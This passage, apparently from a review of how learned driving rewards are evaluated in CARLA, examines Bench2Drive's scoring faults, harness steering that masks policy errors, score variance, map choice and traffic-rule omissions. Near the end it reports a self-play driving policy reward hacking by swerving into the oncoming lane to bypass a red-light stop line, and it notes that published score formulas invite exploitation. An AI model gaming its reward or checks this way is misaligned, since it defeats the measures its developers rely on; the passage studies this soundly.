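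The Leaderboard's long routes contain around 100 hazardous situations each, and even good systems had single-digit scores, which made it hard to tell systems apart. Bench2Drive instead uses 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one situation, such as a car braking hard ahead or a construction site blocking the lane. The routes are spread across CARLA's towns, which the tested policies have usually seen in training, and fall into five groups: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. The driving score still uses the older multiplying factors, but on such short routes stopping early hardly ever raises the average score. For it to do so, the value of I in the formula above would have to be below about 0.001 per kilometre.

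The benchmark reports four main numbers:

- *Driving score* is the familiar product of route completion and penalties.
- *Success rate* is the share of routes that the car finishes without any infraction.
- *Efficiency* compares the car's speed with that of the surrounding traffic.
- *Comfort* is the share of the drive in which acceleration and turning stay within limits taken from human driving.

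Success rate is stricter than the driving score because it doesn't let distance covered make up for harm. All three drives in the example above would count as failures. But the success rate doesn't distinguish a rolled stop sign from a struck pedestrian. TransFuser++ had a driving score of 84.2 but a success rate of 67.3%, so it failed about one route in three. Its success rate was 83% on emergency braking and only 40% on giving way.

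Bench2Drive has changed its rules for the driving score too. According to its change log, in August 2024 its maintainers removed the penalty for slow driving and introduced efficiency and comfort (listed as "smoothness") as separate measures. They also extended the time limit. The model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 with the slow-driving penalty and 73.9 under the newer rules, so an eight-point gap between two papers may come entirely from a difference in rules.

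### A comfort score that counts standing still

In October 2026, researchers at BMW and two universities published *Comfortably Stuck*, an audit of Bench2Drive. They ran eight driving systems on all 220 routes and logged each car's motion in detail. Most of the systems had learned by imitation, but PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules, and only CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning. The audit therefore tests the benchmark, not any learned reward, but studies of learned rewards use the same benchmark.

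Bench2Drive adapted its comfort check from nuPlan. The check covers six quantities, including acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and yaw rate (how fast the car turns). The software cuts each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable only if all six stay within their limits throughout.

The audit found several errors in the code:

- nuPlan's calculation assumes ten measurements per second, but CARLA logs twenty, which puts the jerk out by a factor of two.
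- The code smooths the measurements over only 7 frames, about a third of a second. nuPlan smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and computes jerk over 1.5, which removes more of the noise.
- It compares turning measured in degrees with limits in radians, an error of a factor of about 57.
- What it uses as yaw acceleration is really a smoothed yaw rate, because a step is missing.
- It smooths each one-second segment separately, which distorts the values at both ends.

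Together, these errors make almost every segment in which the car moves count as uncomfortable. A stationary car passes every check, so its comfortable segments add up for as long as it stands still. This explains the 0.97 correlation, across the eight systems, between comfort and time spent stationary.

Correcting the code and smoothing the whole drive before dividing it into segments reduced the correlation to 0.66. A parked car still earned a comfortable segment every second, which kept the correlation from falling further. The auditors therefore divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length, one to two metres each, and scored comfort per stretch. Standing still then added nothing to the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

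| System | Time stationary (%) | Original comfort | Repaired comfort | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7 | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2 | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8 | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1 | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

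The repair moves Orion from seventh place to first and SimLingo from third to last. Its designers acknowledge that the low correlation with standing still shows only that the repair does what they intended, so they also checked the repaired score against efficiency. Faster driving should usually be rougher, and the repaired score does fall as efficiency rises, with a correlation of −0.69. The original score was only weakly related to efficiency, with a correlation of −0.41. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only eight systems.

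Comfort and the original driving score had a correlation of −0.73, which also suggested that driving well through hazards requires a rough ride. After the repair, the correlation weakened to −0.42, and the auditors found no clear relationship once they adjusted for speed. CaRL had the smoothest ride for its speed, although its reward has no comfort term.

### Steering by the test harness

The audit's other findings concern the test harness, the software that runs the routes, passes navigation instructions to the policy and carries out its decisions. Most of these policies output a short path, which a controller must convert into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres ahead on the policy's path and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the route's angle instead of the policy's if the route's angle is smaller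 or the car is tracking its path badly.

The controller was supposed to steady the car on straight roads and help with sudden instructions to turn. In some scenarios, though, it overruled the policy in more than half of the frames. This can put a drifting car back on course and hide the policy's error. It can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle, because a swerve needs a large steering angle and the route usually lies straight ahead.

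To measure the effect, the auditors switched the overruling off and retested UniAD and VAD, two widely cited systems that learned to drive by imitation. They used Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. For comparison, they ran a car that ignores its sensors, holds a constant 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and steers towards the route's target point.

| Car | Default harness | Without overruling | Without overruling, target points corrected |
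|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |

Under the default harness, a car that cannot see came within five points of both UniAD and VAD. This is possible because, under the penalty factors, a car that finished every route but hit one vehicle on each would still score 60. When UniAD had to do its own steering, its score fell to 19.76 and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. VAD's score hardly changed, so the controller had been helping UniAD far more than VAD.

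The last column concerns a separate fault in the target points. In the training data, the target point stays close to the car, typically about 5 metres ahead, and moves smoothly. The harness uses a thinned-out version of the route, so the target jumps from one distant point to the next. For UniAD it was typically 65 metres away, and in 14% of frames it was behind the car. The instruction attached to the point also arrives at a different place on the road than in training, so the car may receive "turn right" well before the junction and "straight on" when it gets there. The training data for UniAD and VAD contained no such inputs.

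The auditors' repair follows the full route and picks as the target the first point at least 4.06 metres ahead, a distance they took from the training data and didn't tune to improve the scores. The typical distance to the target fell to about 6 metres for both systems, and both scored higher. The repair was incomplete for VAD because the target was behind the car in 13% of frames, up from 0.6%, apparently because the car had left its route.

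Ten routes is a very small sample, in which a 30% success rate means three successes. On all 220 routes, with both repairs, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD scored 46.2. The earlier published scores, listed by Zimmerlin and colleagues, were 45.8 for UniAD and 42.4 for VAD. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the tests, but it suggests that UniAD loses about eight points on the full benchmark, much less than the ten routes imply. That loss is still enough to move UniAD from ahead of VAD to behind it.

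Only these two of the eight systems use the default controller, and the auditors didn't check whether the other six receive unfamiliar target points. Researchers comparing two rewards should find out what their harness does, because a controller that steers for both cars can make a bad reward look nearly as good as a better one.

### Predicting closed-loop scores from open-loop ones

Running Bench2Drive takes hours per model, so a faster test that predicted the result would be useful. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results for 15 driving systems, eight of which had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They count NAVSIM as open-loop because the policy cannot revise its plan.

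The older kind of open-loop measure, average distance from the human's path, did not predict the driving score. Across seven systems, its rank correlation with the driving score was −0.36, well within what chance would produce. (A rank correlation ranges from −1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when the two match exactly.) NAVSIM's combined score predicted the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

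Among its components, progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, staying on the drivable area 0.71, time to collision 0.59 and avoiding at-fault collisions only 0.45. The last correlation is low partly because the eight systems hardly differ on collisions, with scores between 97.8 and 99.5. SafeDrive had the best results of the eight on all three safety components but came fifth on Bench2Drive.

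SafeDrive's drop could come from Bench2Drive's penalty for running out of time, as Wang and colleagues say, or from getting blocked. They also blame the penalty for slow driving, but it can't explain the drop because the driving scores they compare come from the newer rules, which leave that penalty out.

Eight systems are a small sample, and they differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Most of the driving scores also come from single runs. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison in a different simulator, nuPlan, covering 83 rule-based and learned planners with privileged state. Distance from the human's path again barely predicted closed-loop scores, while a NAVSIM-style score explained about 70% of their variation. That share rose to 80% when the team also tested each planner from positions near where its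 first plan would have taken it, which gives some indication of whether it can recover from its own errors.

The results suggest that rewards trained to predict NAVSIM's scores, such as DriveReward and the one in IRL-VLA, favour roughly the same driving as closed-loop benchmarks. But that shared preference may be mostly for progress. If the pattern among these eight systems holds, IRL-VLA's trade of slightly more collisions for much more progress could improve a driving score too. Close agreement between the two scores therefore doesn't show that either is a good measure of safety.

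### Repeating the same test

The same policy can get different scores on two runs in CARLA. In CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), the developers compared two runs on the same computer with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. At first the runs differed only in how quickly surface textures loaded. After twenty seconds one pedestrian bumped into another, which made the car wait longer, and the two drives differed from then on. The developers described their experiments as "reproducible, but not entirely deterministic".

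Newer versions of CARLA have a deterministic mode for traffic, but scores still vary. The *FAQ* for LEAD, an open-source driving project, reports that the same trained policy's score typically varies by 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive and 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2, another CARLA benchmark. Wang and colleagues estimate the variation on Bench2Drive at about 5 points between seeds. Hardware and settings affect the result, so neither estimate is likely to hold everywhere.

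The policy can also cause variation. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran two expert drivers three times each on one Bench2Drive route where the car ahead brakes hard. The rule-based PDM-Lite drove at exactly the same speeds each time, so the simulator could produce repeatable runs, at least on that route. The speeds of Think2Drive, which was trained with reinforcement learning, varied by an average of 3 metres per second (11 km/h).

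Training adds further variation. A network starts from random weights, and in reinforcement learning its early random actions also determine what experience it learns from. Testing one trained policy many times doesn't measure how much its score depends on chance in training, so comparing rewards requires several training runs per reward. Many papers skip these extra runs, which take a lot of computing time.

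The 11-point gain from DriveReward's learned reward on Bench2Drive is well beyond the usual variation between runs, but a gap of one or two points isn't. On the Leaderboard, Zimmerlin and colleagues scored 5.2 with one version of their training data and 5.6 with another. That difference is smaller than the variation between identical copies of their driving system, which scored more than a point apart.

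Averaging four independent runs halves the random error of a single run, but it does not remove systematic error. A thousand runs with the default controller would only measure more precisely how UniAD drives with that controller's help. A stable average over 220 short routes also provides little evidence about crashes that happen once in thousands of kilometres.

### The case for public scores

Researchers found these faults because the tests are public. Anyone can download the simulator, read the scoring code and try a car that ignores its sensors. Outsiders can't do this with a company's private tests, which may have similar faults.

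Maintainers do fix problems. CARLA replaced its formula within about three months of the paper by Zimmerlin and colleagues. Bench2Drive's maintainers corrected errors in their ability scores in October 2024 after a user pointed them out. The team that audited the comfort score left the score out of its own later paper.

Repairs to a score come slowly, however, and the old numbers remain in the papers that reported them. Bench2Drive introduced its comfort measure in August 2024, and the audit appeared more than two years later. The repaired score can be computed from just a log of the car's motion, but published releases don't include such logs, so the auditors had to run all eight systems again.

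A public score is also easier to exploit. The teams that stopped their cars early had worked out how to get the best score from a published formula, and reinforcement learning can find such strategies without anyone looking for them. The risk is greatest when the learned reward is an estimate of a benchmark's score, as in RELACS, DriveReward and IRL-VLA. If a car trained on such a reward does well on that benchmark, the training has worked, but the result is no evidence that the benchmark measures safety. Collisions per kilometre, broken down by what the car hit and its speed, would be a better check of safety.

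## The choice of map and task

Even a perfect measure of safety would cover only the situations that came up in the test, and these depend on the map and the task. Premise 2 holds only if the map and task together represent city driving. In most published CARLA studies, they represent a small and fairly easy part of it.

### What the town fixes and what the task adds

A CARLA town fixes the number of lanes, the shape of each junction, the positions of traffic lights and signs, and the speed limit on each street. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, Towns 1 and 2 have relatively simple urban layouts. Town 3 has roundabouts, Towns 4 to 6 have multi-lane highways, and Towns 5 and 6 have car parks. Town 1 has no roundabouts, so driving there does not test how a car handles them.

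The task sets the length of the route, the weather, the number of cars and pedestrians, any scripted hazards, and how the other road users behave. Each can change a result a great deal. A car that mishandles one junction in fifty will complete 98% of routes with a single junction, but only 67% of routes with twenty. A reward that badly underrates collisions with other cars does no visible harm on empty roads.

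The behaviour of the other cars matters as much as their number. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Gigaflow, describes the traffic in three common benchmarks. In CARLA, the other cars follow rules, react to the ego vehicle and can change lanes. The ego vehicle's approach can also trigger scripted events, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. In nuPlan, the other cars keep to the centre of their lane. In Waymax, they follow the paths of recorded human drivers, but a formula adjusts their speed to the traffic ahead.

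Some tests replay recorded traffic, which can't react to the car being tested. *Argus* (2026) shows how much this can distort a result. Its policy learned by *self-play*, which means driving among copies of itself. Among those copies, it averaged 105.9 kilometres between infractions on CARLA's maps. In another simulator, AlpaSim, with replayed traffic, other cars ran into the back of it in 147 scenes because it drove more slowly than the human it had replaced and the recorded cars behind could not brake. Further training on recorded scenes cut the number to 13, but the car had probably just learned to keep pace with traffic that never slows down, rather than to drive more safely.

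### How a map can hide a fault

Suppose researchers fit a reward to recordings of drivers who stay close to 50 km/h in a district where that is the speed limit everywhere. A reward for driving at about 50 km/h fits the recordings as well as a reward for driving at about the limit. Cars trained on the two rewards will also get the same score in any test town with a uniform limit of 50. On a street outside a school with a limit of 30, the car trained to drive at about 50 will be about 20 km/h over the limit.

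The size of a penalty can go unchecked in the same way. For example, a reward might give 1 point for every second the car is moving and subtract 5 for every second it spends in the opposite lane. Suppose a delivery van blocks the road, and passing it takes four seconds in the opposite lane, followed by ten seconds of driving to the destination. Passing earns 4 × (1 − 5) + 10 = −6, while waiting behind the van earns 0, so the car waits until its time runs out. With a penalty of 2 instead of 5, passing earns 6, so the car passes. If nothing ever blocks a lane in the test, the car finishes every route under either reward, and the test doesn't show that a penalty of 5 is too large.

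The fault can also go unnoticed when a test includes the difficult case, because scores are averages. If one route in a hundred has a blocked lane and the car scores zero on it, the average falls by at most one point. A single policy's score on Bench2Drive can vary by that much between runs.

### The 2017 experiments

In the 2017 paper *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared three driving systems. The first was a modular pipeline, in which a neural network interprets the camera image and hand-written rules plan the path. The second was trained to imitate about 14 hours of human driving. The third was trained by reinforcement learning with the hand-written five-term reward for 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of driving. The team developed all three in Town 1 and tested them in both Town 1 and Town 2.

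The four tasks grew harder. The car had to drive straight ahead, then make one turn, then reach any destination in town, and finally do the same among other cars and pedestrians. An attempt succeeded if the car arrived within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end the attempt, and the car was free to ignore speed limits and traffic lights. In the companion study *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), the human driver who supplied the training data also ignored traffic lights and stop signs.

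The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in the weather used for training.

| Task | Town 1: pipeline | Town 1: imitation | Town 1: reinforcement | Town 2: pipeline | Town 2: imitation | Town 2: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98 | 95 | 89 | 92 | 97 | 74 |
| One turn | 82 | 89 | 34 | 61 | 59 | 12 |
| Any destination | 80 | 86 | 14 | 24 | 40 | 3 |
| Any destination, with traffic | 77 | 83 | 7 | 24 | 38 | 2 |

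On the two hardest tasks, every method lost at least half of its success rate in the new town, even though the routes there were shorter. Trips to an unrestricted destination averaged 770 metres in Town 1 and 360 metres in Town 2. New weather was much less of a problem. With traffic in Town 1, the imitating car's success rate went from 83% in familiar weather to 82% in unfamiliar weather, and the pipeline's rose from 77% to 89%. The team attributes the difference between town and weather to the systems having trained in several kinds of weather but in only one town.

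Success rates understate the loss of safety. On the hardest task, the pipeline's success rate fell to about a third of its former level, but its collisions with other cars became 32 times as frequent, from one every 16.4 kilometres to one every 510 metres. The reinforcement-learning car did poorly at nearly everything, but in Town 2 it hit pedestrians less often than the other two systems did, once every 2.55 kilometres. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the reward's large penalty for such collisions may explain this.

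These results can't show whether the reward itself suits new places. The reinforcement-learning car reached only 7% of its destinations in traffic in the town where it had trained, so its success rate had little room to fall in a new one. The team considered several causes for the low rate, including too little tuning and the difficulty of the task. Town 2 also differs from Town 1 in its streets, textures and 3D models. All three systems relied on camera images, so some of the failures probably happened because the systems didn't recognize the road.

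A repeat of the imitation tests supports that suspicion. In 2018 CARLA's developers ran the benchmark three more times on a newer version of the simulator. In familiar weather, the Town 1 results stayed within 3 points of the originals. In Town 2, success rose from 59% to 73% on routes with one turn, from 40% to 61% on routes to any destination, and from 38% to 53% with traffic. The developers attributed the differences to chance and to slightly changed textures. But the three new runs varied by about 3 points or less on these tasks, so the textures are the likelier cause. If so, a slight change in textures raised the new-town success rate by up to 21 points.

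### The towns and tasks that studies choose

The 2017 tasks became a standard benchmark. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) later introduced NoCrash to test imitation in more complex traffic, where the car has to react to several moving objects at once. Both benchmarks use Towns 1 and 2, as do most of the studies in the 2025 review, which covers reinforcement learning, mostly with hand-written rewards. The review attributes the choice of towns partly to some maps being available earlier and partly to researchers preferring simpler settings. Studies of learned rewards have tended to use the same towns. DriveMind's reported results come from Town 2, and the hierarchical version of GAIL was tested in Towns 1 and 2.

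Researchers script most of the driving situations, and many of the tasks are narrow. The review describes a study that held the throttle constant, another in which the car learned to avoid poles and fences but never encountered a moving vehicle, and a third that validated its policy only in Town 5. Most decision-making systems it covers leave out cyclists, scooters or pedestrians. Controllers that drive well on empty roads often drive much worse when other road users appear or visibility drops.

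A narrow task is a sensible way to study one skill. A straight road with one car ahead, for example, isolates how a reward should balance speed against following distance. But a result from such a road is weak evidence for a claim about urban driving in general. The review finds that researchers rarely test on unfamiliar layouts, though a few studies do. One trained a policy on a single left-turn junction and tested it on four others of increasing complexity, and some trained in Towns 1 to 4 and tested in Towns 5 and 6.

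### Importing real traffic

Maps and traffic can also come from real roads. In *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios*, Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues (2020) built nine CARLA maps of places where other researchers had recorded traffic from above. Two are stretches of Californian highway, where the ego vehicle has to change lanes. The other seven are German roundabouts, where it has to leave by the same exit as the recorded driver. The ego vehicle replaces one recorded car, and the rest follow their recorded paths without reacting to it. The scenarios include more than 2,000 lane changes and more than 64,000 roundabout crossings.

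The team randomly assigned 80% of the scenarios to training and 20% to testing. The test scenarios therefore have new traffic but use the same seven roundabouts as training, so a policy could do well by learning the peculiarities of those roundabouts. Keeping one or two roundabouts out of training would have made a harder test from the same data.

Osiński and colleagues compared three hand-written rewards, using policies that received an exact bird's-eye view of the scene. All three gave 1 point for completing the manoeuvre. The table shows the success rate in the test scenarios.

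| Reward | Lane changes (%) | Roundabouts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, failure penalty of 1, and 0.1 for each tenth of the manoeuvre | 82.8 | 91.4 |
| Success and failure penalty only | 74.1 | 82.9 |
| Success and 0.1 for each tenth, no failure penalty | 70.7 | 75.7 |

Rewarding partial progress seems to help by 8 or 9 points. But the same reward and input averaged only 78.7% and 86.2% over three training runs elsewhere in the study, which would reduce the gain to 3 to 5 points. The evidence for the failure penalty is stronger, since scores without it are at least 8 points below even those lower averages.

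The policies' driving is more revealing than the ranking. They generally drove much faster than the humans they had replaced, and they had a few avoidable crashes. The team suspects the cause was the lack of any reward for comfort or for following traffic rules. The replayed traffic may have contributed, because replayed cars can't brake to avoid hitting a slow car from behind.

The highway scenarios also required little attention to the rear. Policies that saw only the area ahead of the car completed 78.2% of lane changes, compared with 78.7% for those with a full view. In a separate test with a single front camera, the policy also usually succeeded, because cars on the highway tend to keep their distance and it could change lanes quickly while the space ahead was clear. In rare cases it crashed into a car behind that it couldn't see. Changing lanes without checking behind is unsafe, but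 it barely lowered the success rate on these two stretches of road.

None of these rewards was learned, though the recordings would suit reward learning. The recordings lack the drivers' steering and pedal inputs, which makes ordinary imitation difficult, but maximum-entropy IRL can work from the paths alone.

### Familiar towns and new ones

A test in a town where the policy has trained measures how well it drives in a familiar place. This is useful because many real driverless services operate only within a fixed area. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that Bench2Drive's test towns also appear in the training data. They call Bench2Drive more of a "training" benchmark than a test of driving in unseen towns.

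The imitation-trained TransFuser++ scores 84.2 on Bench2Drive and 4.4 on CARLA's official validation routes in Town 13, which was not in its training data. The new town does not explain the whole difference, because the tests also differ in route length and penalty formula. Bench2Drive's routes are very short, while the 20 routes in Town 13 total about 250 kilometres.

Collision rates allow a fairer comparison, because Koran and colleagues measured them on the Leaderboard's long routes in both a training town and the new one. TransFuser++ hit other vehicles 1.21 times per kilometre in Town 12, where it had trained, and 1.63 times in Town 13. Collisions with pedestrians rose from 0.03 to 0.20 per kilometre. At the Town 12 rate, a car that completed a 12.5-kilometre route would hit about 15 vehicles, which would limit its score to about 9 under the current formula. So most of the fall from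 84 to 4 comes from longer routes and different scoring. Driving was more dangerous in the new town, especially for pedestrians, but the driving score measures this poorly. Town 13 may also be harder to drive in than Town 12.

Researchers may have already used a test town to fit the learned reward, to train the policy, or both. Fitting a reward in one town, then using it to train and test a policy in a second, shows whether the reward is useful in a new place. Testing a policy in a town where it wasn't trained shows whether the policy drives well in a new place, and a failure may have nothing to do with the reward. DriveReward's test on Bench2Drive was of the first type, because the reward's labels did not come from CARLA but the policy had trained there.

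### Gigaflow

Gigaflow is a strong example of training on a few simulated maps and driving well elsewhere. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used eight maps derived from CARLA's, totalling 136 kilometres of road, and randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored them. Copies of a single policy controlled every road user, up to 150 per map. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres.

The hand-written reward favoured reaching the goal and keeping to the lane, and penalised collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Each simulated driver had randomly chosen weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously while others ran lights or drove against the traffic. The policy received its own weights as input but not those of the other drivers, and had to learn to cope with all of these drivers. It also received privileged simulator state, with some noise added and some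 objects hidden.

On CARLA's benchmark routes, which are 1 to 3 kilometres long and include scripted hazards, Gigaflow's policy beat the best previous system, apparently by 94.7 to 88.3. That system was built specifically for CARLA, whereas Gigaflow's policy had never trained on the benchmark's routes or hazards. The team attributes most of the policy's infractions to the benchmark. By its count, 33% came from gridlock caused by CARLA's own traffic, 20% from pedestrians or cyclists darting into the road without reacting to the car, and 16% from imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights.

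Part of that defence is questionable. A pedestrian who runs out without looking is one of the situations simulators exist to test, and a careful human driver slows down where one might appear. The team replies that avoiding these collisions would take drastic specialisation in this one kind of scenario. That may be true of CARLA's scripted pedestrians, who keep going whatever the car does, but researchers should still check whether driving more slowly would have prevented such collisions before dismissing them.

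The CARLA result is weak evidence about new places because the policy had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps. nuPlan and Waymax provide better evidence because their maps show real cities that the policy had never seen. The policy beat the previous best systems on both. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged only five of the collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the ego vehicle or the scene began with two road users overlapping.

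However, these scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres each, so all 44,097 together amount to less than 4,410 kilometres. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one every 880 kilometres. When the same policy drove on Gigaflow's own maps, among copies of itself set to put safety first, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Waymax scenes contain many difficult interactions and some of the five collisions also involved faulty data or aggressive simulated drivers. But they show how much a safety record can depend on the streets and the other drivers.

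It is hard to tell how much the variety of maps contributed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained a self-play policy only on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policy fell short of Gigaflow on both CARLA and Waymax, but the likely causes the study identifies, such as ignoring stop signs, may have little to do with the map. *TerraZero* (2026) adds variety by taking only the road geometry from real recordings and filling it with randomised traffic, so every map can produce an unlimited number of situations.

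Gigaflow's success is encouraging but indirect evidence about learned rewards. It shows that a policy trained on eight maps with enough varied traffic can drive well on unfamiliar streets. However, its designers chose reward terms meant to apply anywhere, and a reward fitted to recordings from one district might not apply elsewhere.

### What to report

A study that uses a simulated score as evidence about city driving should name the towns used to fit the reward, train the policy and test the policy. It should also report the length of the routes, the number of other road users, the weather, whether the traffic reacts to the car, and whether the task lets the car ignore traffic lights.

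A count of how often the car met each kind of situation, and how often it failed there, is more useful than the names of the towns alone, because a car can cross a town without meeting its hardest junctions. A reader learns far more from "forty left turns across oncoming traffic, three collisions" than from "tested in Town 3". Some researchers now study coverage itself. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, draws on six CARLA towns.

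Evaluations should report results from familiar and new towns separately, using routes of similar length and the same scoring. It also helps to run a reference driver in both, such as the rule-based PDM-Lite. If the reference driver does equally well in both but the trained policy does worse in the new towns, the likely cause is unfamiliarity rather than greater difficulty.

The last comparison is between the test and the real place where the car is meant to drive. If a tenth of the junctions there are roundabouts and the test had none, even a perfect score is no evidence of how the car would handle roundabouts.

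## Leaving traffic rules out of the objective

A test town can have a stop sign at every corner without testing whether cars obey them. If the reward has no penalty for running a stop sign, a car will stop only if something else leads it to. If the score also ignores running signs, a car that never stops can get full marks. "Relaxing the rules" can mean either of these choices or two others, and each changes what a good result means.

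The most informative experiments on omitting traffic rules use hand-written rewards. The problem is at least as serious for learned rewards, because a reward fitted to human driving penalises running a stop sign only if its features represent the sign and the recorded drivers usually stopped.

### Four ways to relax a rule

If a car earns 1 point for every second of progress, it loses three points by stopping at a sign for three seconds. When researchers leave traffic rules out of the reward, the car stops only if stopping serves some other purpose, usually avoiding a collision. Testing this car shows how much lawful driving comes from collision avoidance alone. If the car runs signs, the training hasn't necessarily failed, because the reward has no penalty for running them.

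Researchers can also keep the rule term but give it a small weight. At an empty junction, a penalty of 2 for running the stop sign won't make the car stop, because stopping lowers its reward by 3, but a penalty of 4 will make it stop every time. Some teams, including Gigaflow's, draw the weights at random in training and can then test the policy with every penalty set high. Readers therefore need to know the weights used in both training and testing.

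Making the simulated traffic ignore lights and signs changes the hazards but not the reward. Other cars may cross the junction even when the tested car has a green light, so a good result shows that it can cope with drivers who break the rules. However, crossing on red is then no more dangerous than crossing on green, so a car that only tries to avoid collisions has less reason to stop at a red light.

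Leaving an infraction out of the score affects only what the test can detect, not the driving. The success rates in the 2017 CARLA experiments didn't account for collisions or red lights, so *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) added tests on NoCrash, which counts collisions.

These choices often occur together. In the 2017 experiments, the hand-written reward did not include a term for traffic lights either, so the results provide no evidence about how the agent behaves at red lights.

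### A car with no penalty for running stop signs

The University of Tartu's *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from August 2026, examines rule-breaking in unusual detail. The team trained its policies in a modified version of PufferDrive, on a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of drivable lanes, and tested them in CARLA with privileged state. The hand-written reward gave points for reaching waypoints and penalised collisions, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light, but it did not penalise running a stop sign.

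The team left that penalty out on purpose because its map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the team wanted cars to stop at these lines only when they had to give way. The reward didn't penalise failing to give way either, because the team had not found a general way to detect automatically whether a car had yielded.

Stop-sign violations were common in CARLA, which does penalise them. The team watched recordings of 117 of these violations, along with 110 red-light violations by the Transformer policy, the larger of its two models.

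| Violation | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | No other vehicle was there, or none that the car had to deal with | 62% |
| Stop sign | The car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| Stop sign | The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |
| Red light | The light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line | about 84% |
| Red light | The car went around the stop line through the oncoming lane | about 16% |

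The policy mostly treated stop signs as the team intended, stopping only when another vehicle was near. But in about 16 of the 117 violations, it should have stopped for safety and didn't. Because this is a share of violations, it doesn't measure how often the policy behaved dangerously per stop sign it met. Two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

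The team also built 63 scenarios on the Tartu map in which two cars would collide if both kept a constant speed. One was on a main road and the other approached from a side road with a stop line. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scenario, where the car on the side road now gave way. The policy therefore seems to have decided who went first without using the stop lines.

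That works when the same policy drives both cars, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not brake in time. The absence of collisions in these scenarios is weak evidence that the policy would be safe among people who rely on the sign.

The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. In 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and cut across in front of them in 15%. The team counts both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives a rate of 85%, though a pedestrian might view a car passing just behind them less favorably. The reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians, and the policy's input didn't label them as pedestrians, although the policy could infer this from their size and speed.

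The policy learned some lawful driving without a specific penalty. In 128 scenarios where the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. For left turns, though, it usually changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn. Being in the correct lane presumably helped the policy meet its objective by making turns easier and avoiding conflicts with other cars, whereas stopping at an empty junction had no such benefit.

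### A red-light penalty with a gap in it

The red-light violations need a different explanation, because the reward did penalise running red lights, and the team set that penalty to the top of its training range for the tests. About 84% of the violations came from a mismatch between the training penalty and CARLA's definition of a violation. In training, the reward penalised the car if any part of it was over the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction.

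The remaining 16% were reward hacking. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so a car could swing into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and drive through on red without being penalized. This is worse than running the light in its own lane, since it adds the risk of a head-on collision. The team proposes an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. It also finds it puzzling that Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran red lights in CARLA, since as far as the team knows, Gigaflow's lights and penalties worked in much the same way.

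The training conditions may have made the car more likely to exploit the gap. All lights were off in half of the episodes. In the rest, each light started in a random state and changed at random times, so a red light gave little indication of whether crossing traffic was about to move. The penalty was almost the only reason to stop, and the car could avoid it by going around the line.

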